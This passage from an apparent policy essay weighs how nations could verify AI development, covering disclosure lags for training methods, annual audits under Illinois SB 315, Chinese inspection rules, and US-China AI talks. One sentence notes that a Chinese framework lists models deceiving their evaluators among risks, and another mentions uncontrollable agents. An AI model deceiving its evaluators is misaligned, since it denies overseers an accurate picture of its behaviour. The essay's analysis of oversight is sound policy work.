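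A lag long enough to protect a developer from its closest rival may not protect it from a smaller country or a criminal group, which might find an old recipe useful for years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's study on similar grounds. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing so much made METR's work harder to check. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy, though it could still be right.

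Verification between two states doesn't require publication. The verifier could read the details in a secure room and publish only its conclusion, but then the many outside readers who might have noticed something it missed would never see them, and the details might still leak. The AI Futures Project's Plan A favours near-immediate publication, which gives up secrecy in return for outside scrutiny and so doesn't rely on secrets becoming less sensitive over time. The case for keeping methods secret would be stronger under a treaty that banned dangerous AI research altogether, since even old methods would show people how to do the banned research. The treaty's inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and report to governments without describing the methods they found.

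### Inspections in Illinois and China

American states have mostly focused on what companies must publish about their safety procedures, which is a much smaller demand than opening training records. The Illinois bill that Hattingh examined in September 2025 would have required each large developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year, mainly to check whether the developer followed its own safety protocol. The developer could remove trade secrets from the published protocol, and Hattingh doubted that an auditor the developer had chosen would have the interest or expertise to dispute those removals. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which also provides for annual audits.

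An annual audit can look at current records, so it needs no disclosure lag, but the interval between audits has a similar effect on deterrence. A developer that breaks a rule the day after one audit may have 12 months before the next. If the response then takes two months, the penalty comes in month 14. That is soon enough to deter a violation whose gain is constant, but if the gain doubles every four months, it is nearly twice the longest delay that would still deter. Annual audits can check whether a company follows its written procedures, but they would be a weak defence against a secret attempt to build a far more powerful model.

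Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express. The measures also impose duties on how companies handle and label training data. They apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Some security assessments come before launch, and other duties continue afterwards.

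Chinese rules leave gaps that matter for verification. A model used only inside a laboratory involves no public service, and releasing weights for download may not clearly count as providing one. The rules also don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory during development. A newer Chinese safety framework recommends that developers check safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks, but it is only guidance and creates no right of access.

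In both countries, then, the people who examine a company's work at home don't have to wait until its secrets are old. A treaty could therefore have each government inspect its own developers immediately, give the other side a verdict, and share the details behind it after the lag. This would catch a company that was deceiving its own government. If the government itself ordered the violation, its inspectors would certify a false record, and the rival would find out only once it received the details, and perhaps not even then. The sealed checks would still have to cover that case.

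### The talks between the United States and China

The US and China have not yet agreed to anything that would need a disclosure lag. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe it as a chance to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and add a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. VOA reported at the time that the arrangement for reporting serious incidents was not yet operating.

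In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Old training records would help little with monitoring, since they don't show who approved a particular strike.

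Zhao expects cooperation to be easiest on incident warnings, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. An incident warning must arrive within hours to be useful, but the sender can describe what a system did without explaining how it trained the system. Sharing test methods also reveals little about training, and could help later because both sides would have to accept the tests used in any sealed check.

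A limit on training would require much more, and both governments were moving away from such a limit in November. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Tighter chip controls make efficient training methods more valuable to Chinese laboratories, so American developers would have reason to demand a longer lag than the one used in the calculations here.
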